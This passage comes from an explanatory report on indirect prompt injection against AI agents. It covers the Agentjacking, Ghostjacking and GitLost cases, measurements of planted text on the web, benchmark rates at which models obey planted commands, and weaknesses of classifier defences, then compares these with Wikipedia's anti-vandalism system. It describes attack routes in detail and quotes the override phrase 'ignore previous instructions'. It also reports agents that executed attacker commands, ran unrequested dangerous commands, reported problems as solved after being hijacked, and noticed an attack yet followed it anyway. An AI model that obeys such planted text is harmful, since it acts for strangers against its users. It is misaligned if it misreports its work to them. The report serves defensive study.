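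Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. Sentry has a point, because its service has to accept errors from every visitor's browser, and a made-up error message can look exactly like a real one. But Tenet's text also worked because the agent saw it laid out like Sentry's own guidance, and Sentry could change how its MCP server presents visitors' text.

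Tenet extended the attack to other services and presented the results in August 2026 at DEF CON, a security conference, under the name "Ghostjacking". *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes three versions, including one for Cloudflare. Cloudflare's firewall blocks a suspicious request to a website and records it word for word in a log, so an attacker can put text in the log by sending a request that the firewall will block. If an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads that text. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent then changed the company's domain settings, which direct its web traffic and email, to point to the attacker, and reported the problem as solved.

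For Datadog, a monitoring service, Tenet used another kind of key that websites publish, and found more than 2,700 of them. In one version of the Sentry attack, Tenet reached the coding agent through Sentry's own AI, Seer, which read the planted event and repeated the false fix as its own conclusion. The coding agent then received a stranger's instruction as advice from Sentry. An agent that distrusted raw error messages could still have followed that advice.

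Coker reports that in Tenet's test, Ghostjacking succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, on a set-up that Cloudflare recommends. If Tenet ran only ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A month earlier, Trajectory Labs had failed to redirect Claude Code when its automatic checks were on. Coker doesn't say which model or settings Tenet used, so the two results may not contradict each other.

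Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable is much weaker. It seems to rest on 42% of those companies using Cloudflare and 48% using Datadog. A company is at risk only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can act on them, and Tenet's figures don't measure how many do. Tenet reported its findings to all three vendors in June, and Coker mentions no reply from any of them.

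### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets maintainers describe a chore, such as sorting issues, in plain English and have an agent do it whenever a certain event occurs. GitHub previewed the product in February 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that GitHub opened it to every repository on its site on 28 October.

The product has more protection than anything Invariant or Khan attacked. The agent works in an isolated environment with restricted network access. It can't write to GitHub directly, so it proposes a comment and a separate job posts it. Nevertheless, *GitLost* (Levi, 2026), published in July, describes how Noma Security got such an agent to publish a file from a private repository.

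Noma's workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The issue, in a public repository, looked like a message from a sales executive with a few follow-up questions, one of which concerned a file in a private repository. The agent read the file and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub's built-in guardrail should have prevented this but failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma used its own repositories, so no real organisation lost anything.

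An attacker would need a free GitHub account to open an issue, so Levi slightly overstates the case in saying that no credentials are needed. In this set-up, someone or something also had to assign the issue. Levi says an automated rule did so, whereas MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) says the researchers did it themselves. Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers.

A bigger dispute concerns the agent's authority. MCP Directory examined the demonstration's public files and found that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The agent could read the private repository because Noma had given it a separate, broader token. Several developers objected on the issue's own page that Noma chose this setup, which GitHub's documentation advises against, and that it didn't reveal a flaw in GitHub. MCP Directory replies that every demonstration has to create the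 condition it demonstrates, and that the important question is how many organisations have given an agent a similar token. Some probably have, because one token is easier to manage than one per repository, but nobody seems to have counted.

GitHub also offers a filter that could block a stranger's issue, because it withholds content from an agent if the content's author ranks below a chosen level of trust. The workflow's configuration, as quoted by MCP Directory, includes the filter but leaves the level to be set when the workflow runs. According to GitHub's documentation from May 2026, if a public repository's owner has chosen no level, the default admits only trusted authors, such as the owner and members of the organisation. The published files do not show which level applied in Noma's run.

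Even at that default, the issue could have reached the agent in two ways. If Noma opened it from the account that owned the repository, the filter would have let it through as the owner's text, though it would have stopped the same issue from a stranger. Or the text may never have passed through the filter, which checks only what GitHub's tools return to the agent. A workflow bypasses the filter if it copies an issue straight into the prompt, as Cline's did with the title. The public record doesn't show which account opened the issue or which route its text took. GitLost is therefore good evidence against the guardrail, but it doesn't test the filter.

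Noma told GitHub before publishing and proposed adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. In July, The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not added the note and had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site.

### Authorised actions, unauthorised results

In all seven cases, the service that carried the planted text worked as designed, and the agent used only permissions that someone had given it. The table gives the probable route for Cline.

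| Case | What the service did | What the agent was allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Returned a public issue | Read private repositories and open pull requests |
| Copilot | Passed on an issue that a maintainer had assigned | Run commands and propose code |
| ForcedLeak | Saved a web form as a customer record | Look up other records and include images in its answers |
| Cline | Started the agent when someone opened an issue | Install packages |
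| Agentjacking | Accepted an error event with a valid key | Run commands on the developer's machine |
| GitLost | Started the agent when someone assigned an issue | Read a private file and propose a public comment |
| Ghostjacking (Cloudflare) | Blocked a request and logged it | Change the domain's settings |

There were ordinary security failures too. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list, and whoever published the false version of Cline used a stolen token. But these came after the agent had followed a stranger's text, or probably had in Cline's case.

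Conventional security software has trouble with such attacks because it looks for malware, stolen passwords and forbidden connections. According to The Next Web, Tenet says that its version of the attack, which it calls the "Authorised Intent Chain", got past firewalls, access controls and the software that monitors employees' computers. Tenet sells an alternative to these products, but its explanation also fits the cases that other companies staged and that of Tymshare's compiler, the original confused deputy.

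When nothing has malfunctioned, each party can plausibly say the problem is someone else's. Invariant cleared GitHub's server of blame, Sentry declined to fix the root cause, and developers blamed Noma for its own token. The people who connected an agent to a source and gave it permissions made most of the decisions that mattered, and they may not have known who could write to that source. They could have granted fewer permissions, as Cline now plans to do. Where an agent needs its permissions to do its job, checking whether it is allowed to post a comment or run a command will not stop these attacks, because those actions are allowed. The check would also have to consider whose text led to the action.

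## How common is planted text, and how often does it work?

In 2026 researchers published some of the first large measurements of how much planted text agents meet in ordinary use and how often models act on it. Demonstrations can't show either. Most of the measurements cover public web pages, which are the easiest source to search.

### Planted text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). These made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. The researchers collected phrases typical of planted instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in synonyms to get 3,963 phrases in total. They found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then checked the matches, some individually and others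 in groups with the same wording and layout, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system.

This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. More than half of the matches were other kinds of text, such as tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. The reviewers also recorded who wrote each injection.

| Writer | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
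|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people who post jobs | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Commenters and other users | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

An agent's user approved none of these people, so all three groups are strangers. Site operators are the easiest to deal with, because an agent can avoid their text by avoiding their site. Contributors and commenters write on someone else's site, which the user may have good reason to trust. The bug-sorting agent faces this situation, but only 19.4% of the injections are of this kind.

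Counting injections makes commenters look rarer than they are, however, because operators averaged 54 injections per host and commenters fewer than three. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. An operator can add a line to the server's settings once, and the server will send it with every page. Commenters' injections turned up on 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%.

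Few of the writers were trying to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by purpose, with some having more than one, and found only 13 requests for secrets. In 8,894 cases the aim was to spoil the model's output, for example by making it return random numbers. There were 4,093 attempts to keep personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems, and 3,096 traps for bots, such as an instruction in a job advertisement for any AI writing an application to include a telltale phrase.

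All these counts are lower bounds. A keyword search misses text in most other languages, unusual wording, text inside images, and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Common Crawl omits most content behind a login, and it doesn't contain companies' error feeds, support tickets or mailboxes.

The search also finds only attacks that contain one of 3,963 phrases typical of attacks. It could miss a fake error message that presents a command as the recommended fix, or a false comment that a bug is a duplicate. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task, but this is largely what they searched for.

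Google reported a similar search in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases in several editions of Common Crawl, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. The number of injections in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, and a single operator can add hundreds of injections by changing one setting, so the number of attackers may have grown by much less or much more than 32%.

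Most of the planted text Google found was unsophisticated, such as pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. One of those attempts lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Some criminals put more effort into planted text. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this has worked on a real ad checker. The article itself opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, so planted text can also be well meant.

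In July 2026 Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two more campaigns. One uses pages that pose as documentation for a Python package and appear at the top of searches for it. Hidden text in the pages says that buying a three-dollar licence will fix an error. The other imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and uses hidden text to describe the fake site as the official one. Zscaler, which sells protection against such pages, doesn't show that any agent outside its own tests paid. The first scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than the price of the licence.

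### How often models follow it

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text they had found works. They picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked every answer by hand. The models followed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Form of the page | Followed the planted text | Gave no usable answer |
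|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the code of the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8% of the plain-text injections, while the other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

The researchers' explanation is that markup shows when text is hidden, and that removing it makes a hidden instruction look like an ordinary sentence. Part of the gap arose because many HTML pages were too long for some of the models, which then gave no answer and so couldn't follow the instruction. If we count only usable answers, the rate for HTML rises to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. A snapshot may also omit some hidden text, so that the model never receives it. Even so, the plain-text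 result is awkward for developers, because removing markup is an easy way to save tokens.

If one page in 124,000 contains planted text and 3.9% of attempts succeed, an agent reading pages at random would follow planted text about once in three million pages. Agents don't read at random, though, so attackers can put text where agents are likely to find it. A scammer can build a page around a particular error message to reach agents that search for it, and a stranger who writes to a bug tracker can often tell that an agent will read the report.

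Rates are much higher when the text fits the agent's job. In LogJack, Shah planted 32 attacks in cloud logs and similar records and ran each five times on eight models. The models' job was to investigate and fix faults, and they could issue commands, which the test software intercepted. Shah counted an attack as successful only if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. In a second condition, the prompt told the model to report its findings and not to fix anything. Shah also ran ten harmless records to see how often the models issued dangerous commands without an attack.

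| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to report | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
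| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the model only to report almost eliminated the problem for every model except Llama. But the agent then fixed nothing, so this instruction only suits jobs that don't require fixes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but the planted text still seems to have affected it. It ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials, compared with none in 50 trials on harmless records. It did this even though it identified the attack in 72% of the trials. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a live system. In six trials on the web pages, Khodayari and colleagues also saw models point out the planted text and follow it anyway. A warning in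 an agent's answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of models explains little of the gap between the two studies. Llama 3.3 70B ran 86.2% of Shah's planted commands. Its close predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, was one of three large models in the web trials, which together followed planted text in 14 of 1,200 trials. Even if all 14 cases came from Llama 3.1, its rate was 3.5%.

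The planted text itself better explains why these instructions fail. People who plant instructions on web pages usually don't know what task an AI agent will be doing when it reads them, so they write the same line for all crawlers. That line tends to ask for something absurd, such as random numbers in the middle of a summary. Its wording is also well known by now, so developers can train models to resist it.

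Shah's text answers the question the agent is working on. An agent looking for the cause of a crash finds a log entry containing a cause and a command to fix it, often citing a company procedure that doesn't exist. In all five trials of each attack, GPT-4o resisted the bluntest one, which was presented as a system override, but followed the instructions in one that cited a fake procedure number. Tenet's 85% for Agentjacking also comes from text written to look like the fix a developer had asked for.

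The agents in the two studies also had different powers. A model writing a summary can at worst produce a bad summary, whereas Shah's agents had tools for changing a live system and instructions to use them. This may be why Llama also ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless records.

Tailored text often fails as well. Zscaler gave 26 models a web browser and a simulated means of payment with no spending limit, and four of them paid for the fake licence: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given it alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given it alone. None of the 26 models was fooled when the real DeBank site was also provided for comparison. This suggests that a reliable source in the same context can protect an agent from a false one, at least when both cover the same question.

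### What the newest models' developers report

A *system card* is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports that the model achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) cites figures from the same card showing that, in programming tasks, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

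According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed OpenAI's tests when the attack came directly through the chat. It failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is how strangers' text reaches an agent.

These results are from last summer. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, which again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

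A model's attack success rate varies with the benchmark and with how the attack arrives. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 8.8% of the planted commands in LogJack. On LivePI, another benchmark for indirect prompt injection, its overall attack success rate was 10.7%, the lowest of five models in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 29.6%. But when the attack arrived in a group chat, the rate was 100% for all five models, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. There were only 15 such cases, but that is enough to rule out a low rate. Perhaps a message from another member of the group looks too much like one from the user.

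The success rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, persistent attackers got through more than half the time. To find out how safe its bug-sorting agent is, a project therefore needs to test it with bug reports, the agent's real tools, and an attacker who can file more than one report.

### Filters that read the text

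A *content classifier* is a program, often a small language model, that reads text before the agent does and estimates how likely it is to contain planted instructions. Its developers train it on examples of attacks and of harmless text. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system either blocks text that scores above it or sends that text to a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

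Shah ran several of these products on the LogJack attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's product didn't inspect tool results. Yet the classifiers caught the same planted text when Shah removed the surrounding log. According to Shah, developers train the classifiers on blunt phrases, and a log's timestamps and service names make a command look like routine work. When Shah reported the result to Google, the company replied that its reward programme didn't cover ways around its safety guardrails.

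The only attack that Azure caught was the system override, which GPT-4o had resisted in every trial. The filter would have let through the attack that worked on GPT-4o every time. A filter that misses 1% of attacks and a model that follows 1% of them would together let through one attack in 10,000 only if their failures were independent, and a well-disguised text is likely to get past both.

False alarms are a problem even for a very good filter, because malicious items are so rare. Suppose that one item in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million items, 100 are malicious, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged item is malicious is

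P(malicious | flagged) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

so about 1% of the alarms are right. To be right half the time, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless item in 10,000. Spam filters have an easier time in this respect, because a much larger share of email is spam.

In the 200 days it would take a project to receive 10,000 reports and comments at 50 a day, its maintainers would see about 100 false alarms and one real attack. After dozens of false alarms, many maintainers would stop looking closely, much as most of the developers in Anthropic's permission study approved a dangerous command. If the filter deletes what it flags instead of alerting maintainers, the project loses about 100 genuine messages.

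Some of those messages could be important. A report of a prompt-injection flaw has to describe the attack and may quote it, so the filter is especially likely to block it. Both web searches also had trouble separating descriptions of attacks from real ones. Google found that most of the matches from a simple search were educational material about prompt injection, so it needed a larger model and then people to sort them.

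### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, and the model treats text from a tool as data, not as instructions. The software marks where each part begins, and the training examples include documents with planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues cite two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ trains the model on such examples to answer the request and ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign uses pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted text, and trains the model to favour the first. Khodayari and colleagues say existing defences are effective in controlled settings, but that it is unclear whether they work on real web pages, which are long and full of markup.

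Unlike a filter, this training lets the agent keep all the text it reads, so it can treat a bug report that quotes an attack as a bug report. But the ranking gives little guidance when the user has asked the agent to act on what it finds, as in Shah's tests, and it doesn't help against false information.

### Attackers who adapt and try again

Most published tests of these defences use a fixed set of attacks, but attackers can study a defence and then write text to get around it. The title of a 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, refers to this advantage. Shah cites another 2025 paper, by Zhan and colleagues, in which attacks adapted to the defences got past all eight tested.

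An attacker can automate much of this work with software that writes a version of the text, checks whether it gets through, changes the wording and repeats. In the review by Wang and colleagues, 14 of the 37 attack papers use this kind of automated search. Some of these methods need access to the model's internal values, but 28 of the 37 papers describe attacks that don't. Defence papers still mostly test against handwritten templates, which Wang and colleagues say creates a "false sense of security".

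They also tested eight defences, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Those that only inspect or rewrite text needed little computation but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Those that control the agent's actions were stricter, but some took up to three times the usual computation and others blocked so many steps that the agent couldn't finish complex tasks.

Repetition helps the attacker even without any cleverness. Suppose that each attempt gets past a defence with probability 1%, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

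1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The odds are the same whether one project receives 100 reports or 100 projects receive one each, and filing a report on an open bug tracker takes almost no effort.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter usually gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker gains little by resending it, and a reworded version may fail for the same reason. The 63% figure is therefore too high for an attacker who makes little effort. But many filters are sold commercially or free to download, and the figure can be far too low for a careful attacker who has access to the same one. That attacker can run the 100 attempts in private and send the project only the one that worked.

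The same calculation matters for reading system cards. Digital Applied reports that the tests behind the 0.41% figure allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is extremely hard to attack. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts on Claude Code don't show which reading is right, because even with a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, all 720 would fail about one time in 18.

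A defence would have to stop all but one in 10,000 attempts to keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts below 1%. The alternative is to allow fewer attempts, for example by blocking an account after its second suspicious report. But an attacker can open more accounts, and defenders can rarely tell from the text of 100 reports that one person wrote them all.

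## How does Wikipedia stay usable when anyone can edit it?

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on programs and volunteers to remove the bad ones afterwards. Each month in 2025, people made about 4.5 million edits to the English edition and opened its pages about 7.6 billion times, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*. The foundation hosts Wikipedia, but volunteers write the articles and do most of the policing.

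On Wikipedia, *vandalism* means deliberately harmful editing, from swear words to invented facts. Several defences act on a vandal's edit in turn, some before anyone can see it.

### Before the edit appears

An *edit filter* is a rule that Wikipedia's software applies to every edit when the editor tries to save it. Vaseva and Müller-Birn (2020), in *You Shall Not Publish*, examined the 954 filters that volunteers had written for English Wikipedia by January 2019, of which 201 were active. A filter can test both the text of an edit and facts about the editor. Filter 50, for example, catches "shouting" by checking whether a new user has added a run of capital letters to an article. It ignores edits that replace text already in capitals.

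When an edit matches a filter, the software can log it, tag it for others to check, limit how often the editor can repeat it, show a warning, or refuse to save it. Volunteers usually set a new filter to log only, so they can see what it would catch. Under their guidelines, a filter should refuse only edits that nearly all well-meaning editors would reject. The software can also block users automatically, but English Wikipedia has never used that option, because many volunteers were uneasy about a program banning people.

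Of the 201 active filters, 91 were hidden from the public, because a determined vandal could read a rule and make edits that avoid it. A vandal can still probe a hidden filter by trial and error, but every match goes into a log, and a bot reports people to the administrators when they set off certain filters. This makes probing riskier than testing a commercial filter in private.

Each filter slows down every edit a little, so the volunteers limit the total number of conditions the filters can check. Within that limit, filters can catch crude or very specific patterns, but they can't check whether a date of birth is right.

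### The first few seconds

ClueBot NG is a program that scores new edits with a neural network trained on edits that people have labelled. If the score is above a threshold, the bot *reverts* the edit, meaning it restores the earlier version of the page, usually within seconds.

ClueBot NG's operators choose its threshold by deciding what share of good edits they are willing to have it revert by mistake. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* gives the current limit as 0.1%, at which the bot catches about 40% of vandalism. At an earlier limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%.

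To see the downside of the change, suppose that 5% of edits are vandalism, roughly the share of damaged versions that Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) found in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*. Out of 100,000 edits, 5,000 would be vandalism and 95,000 would be good.

| | Limit of 0.25% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism reverted | 2,750 | 2,000 |
| Vandalism missed | 2,250 | 3,000 |
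| Good edits reverted | about 238 | 95 |
| Share of reverts that are wrong | 8% | 4.5% |

The stricter limit lets through 750 more acts of vandalism to spare about 140 good edits. That is sensible if people catch most of the missed vandalism later, since a newcomer whose honest edit is removed may not come back. Volunteers argued about this during the bot's trial. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the user Crispy1989 defended the 0.25% limit as acceptable because the bot would remove over half of all vandalism, and another volunteer wanted to restrict how often the bot could revert the same person.

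Even at the looser limit, more than 90% of reverts in this example are correct, compared with only 1% of alarms from the imagined filter for planted text in the previous section. ClueBot NG does better because vandalism is far more common than planted text, and because it can miss most vandalism and still be useful.

### Scores for patrollers

*Patrollers*, the volunteers who check recent edits, can't read all of them. ORES, a scoring service launched in 2015, predicted which edits were damaging, based on examples that volunteers had judged. The foundation has since built *revert-risk models*, which estimate how likely an edit is to need reverting. Tools such as Huggle list suspicious edits, and a patroller can revert one and warn its author in a few clicks.

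*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a vandalism-detection model for Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, explains why a probability is often more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. The same probability can be used to rank edits for patrollers to review and, above a stricter threshold, to revert them automatically.

A model can easily learn that edits made without an account are more often vandalism, and then penalise good edits made that way. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes a revert-risk model designed to reduce this bias and to serve many languages at once. The model doesn't consider changes to references, images or tables, so it has little evidence of vandalism when someone replaces a good citation with a bad one.

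The foundation's Automoderator reverts edits whose revert-risk score exceeds a threshold that each language community sets. Chris Albon, who worked on such tools at the foundation, recalls that Turkish Wikipedia chose about 0.985.

Early in 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation compared Automoderator with the existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia, using 4,508 edits from the last week of January. It set the threshold at 0.87, at which it had estimated that about 1% of reverts would be wrong. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 edits, compared with about 30 for the existing bot. All the people and bots on the site together had reverted only 509, so at least 70 of Automoderator's reverts, or about one in eight, would have removed edits that nobody had reverted.

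Some of those edits may have been vandalism that everyone missed. The foundation's staff doubted that Simple English editors miss so much. They thought the threshold was probably wrong for that site because they had derived it from Indonesian Wikipedia. On Romanian Wikipedia, a volunteer's bot uses the same model with a threshold of 0.95, and other people undid 1.7% of its reverts. The same score evidently means different things on different sites, so a threshold needs testing on the site that will use it.

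### Watchlists, protection and blocks

A plausible lie may get past all these programs, but people who know the subject may still catch it. A *watchlist* shows a volunteer the latest changes to pages they follow. Wikipedia keeps every version of a page, along with the account or network address behind it, and can display any two versions side by side. A watcher can see what changed, check the editor's other changes, and restore the old text almost instantly.

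If the damage continues, an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, can *protect* the page. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are no longer new, and full protection limits it to administrators. An administrator can also block the vandal's account or IP address, but the vandal may open another account, so one hidden filter logs suspicious account creations. In January 2016, 71,902 of the 372,907 filter matches came from new accounts, and this filter produced most of those 71,902.

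These defences also share information. Vaseva and Müller-Birn describe a filter that tags any edit undoing one of ClueBot NG's reverts, which makes restored vandalism easier to notice.

### How much damage readers see

Readers care about how often they open a damaged page, even if Wikipedia's reviewers may be quick. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated how often this happened on English Wikipedia from September 2002 to October 2006. They counted a version as damaged if someone later reverted it with a comment about vandalism or with an anti-vandalism tool. They used server logs and older traffic data to estimate how many people had viewed each version.

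Out of 51 billion page views, 188 million, or 0.37%, were of damaged pages. By October 2006 the figure was 0.67%, about one view in 150. Three judges checked a sample by hand and found that 77% of the versions flagged as damaged were damaged, and that the method had found 62% of the damaged versions. Correcting for both errors would raise the estimate by about a quarter, but it would still leave out any damage that nobody had yet reverted.

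Most damage did not last. Editors and bots repaired 42% of incidents before the page was viewed more than once, but 11% lasted for more than 100 views and 0.75% for more than 1,000. In early 2006 someone deleted the entire text of the article "Message", which stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. The page was then Google's top result for that word, but people edited it only about once every 19 days. Across Wikipedia, the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it, so a popular page may have very few people looking after it.

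ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's most active bot, went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments and found that the time before a bad edit was reverted almost doubled. A smaller share of bad edits was reverted quickly, but people eventually reverted the rest. Wikipedia could therefore manage without the bot, though readers saw bad edits for longer.

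False information is harder to find than obscenity. Priedhorsky and colleagues classified a sample of 308 incidents by hand and found misinformation in 20% of them, but the judges often disagreed about which ones contained it. For months, Wikipedia's article on the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied a more elaborate kind of lie, hoax articles about people, things or events that never existed. Hoaxes differed from genuine articles in their structure, in how they connected to the rest of Wikipedia, and in who had created them. People were not very good at telling the two apart, and a classifier that used these differences did much better. A hoaxer will find it harder to get other editors to link to an article than to write a convincing one. The bug-sorting agent similarly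 had to look beyond the words when three new accounts reported lost files.

### Review before publication

On some editions of Wikipedia, editors check changes before most readers see them. German Wikipedia uses a system called *flagged revisions*, which normally shows readers the last version that an experienced editor has approved, so a newcomer's edit waits for review. English Wikipedia uses a similar system, *pending changes*, but only on selected pages. Administrators can use it instead of semi-protection so that new users can still propose edits.

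Reviewing edits before publication hides obvious vandalism from most readers, even if nobody notices it for a day. But it delays good edits too. If 5% of newcomers' edits are damaging, 19 good ones wait for every bad one. The wait can also grow quickly. If 1,000 edits arrive each day and reviewers check 950, the queue reaches 5,000 after 100 days. A new edit then waits more than five days, which may make a correction to a news story useless.

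Reviewing every edit to the English Wikipedia would take about 1,250 hours a day, given its 4.5 million edits a month and the 30 seconds per edit that Priedhorsky and colleagues assumed. This is why such review systems let established editors' changes through without a wait.

Delaying edits may also reduce contributions, since newcomers who can't see their edit on the page have less reason to make another. Repairing pages after publication discourages newcomers too. Halfaker and colleagues (2013) blamed part of the fall in newcomers' retention on Wikipedia's strict quality control and the automated tools that reject contributions. A newcomer may well mind a revert within seconds more than a day in a queue, so it isn't obvious which system drives more people away.

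Cosley and colleagues, cited by Priedhorsky and colleagues, found that review after publication eventually produces the same quality as review before it, so the choice mostly affects what readers see in the meantime. When reviewers fall behind, review before publication leaves readers with older articles, as on German Wikipedia, and review after publication leaves them with more damaged ones, as on English Wikipedia.

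### Text written by AI

Volunteers have long judged newcomers partly by their writing. Someone who wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject probably deserved some trust. Wiki Education supports university courses that edit Wikipedia. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, explains in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that AI makes writing an unreliable signal of whom to trust. AI also lets people who want to promote a company or a cause produce neutral-sounding text in bulk, which used to take real effort.

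The amount of AI-generated text on Wikipedia is hard to measure because detectors make mistakes. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two detectors to wrongly flag about 1% of human text and found a marked increase in flagged text among recent pages. Ross ran another detector on 3,078 articles created through Wiki Education's programmes since 2022. It flagged 178, or 5.8%, and none from before the launch of ChatGPT. The articles came from supervised courses, so the figure may not apply to Wikipedia as a whole.

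AI-written text also takes longer to check. A patroller can recognise a swear word in a second, but according to Ross, AI-written text usually fails when someone checks whether a source supports a particular claim, which a volunteer can only do by opening the source.

English Wikipedia responded in August 2025 by letting administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly." In December, English Wikipedia added an edit filter for possible AI-written text.

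On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia's volunteers banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. By then reports about such text were overwhelming them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Another guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, allows editors to revert a series of contributions without reviewing them if the contributor has a history of using AI. This will remove some good edits, but it spares volunteers from reviewing text that takes much longer to check than to generate.

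### When the writer chooses the moment

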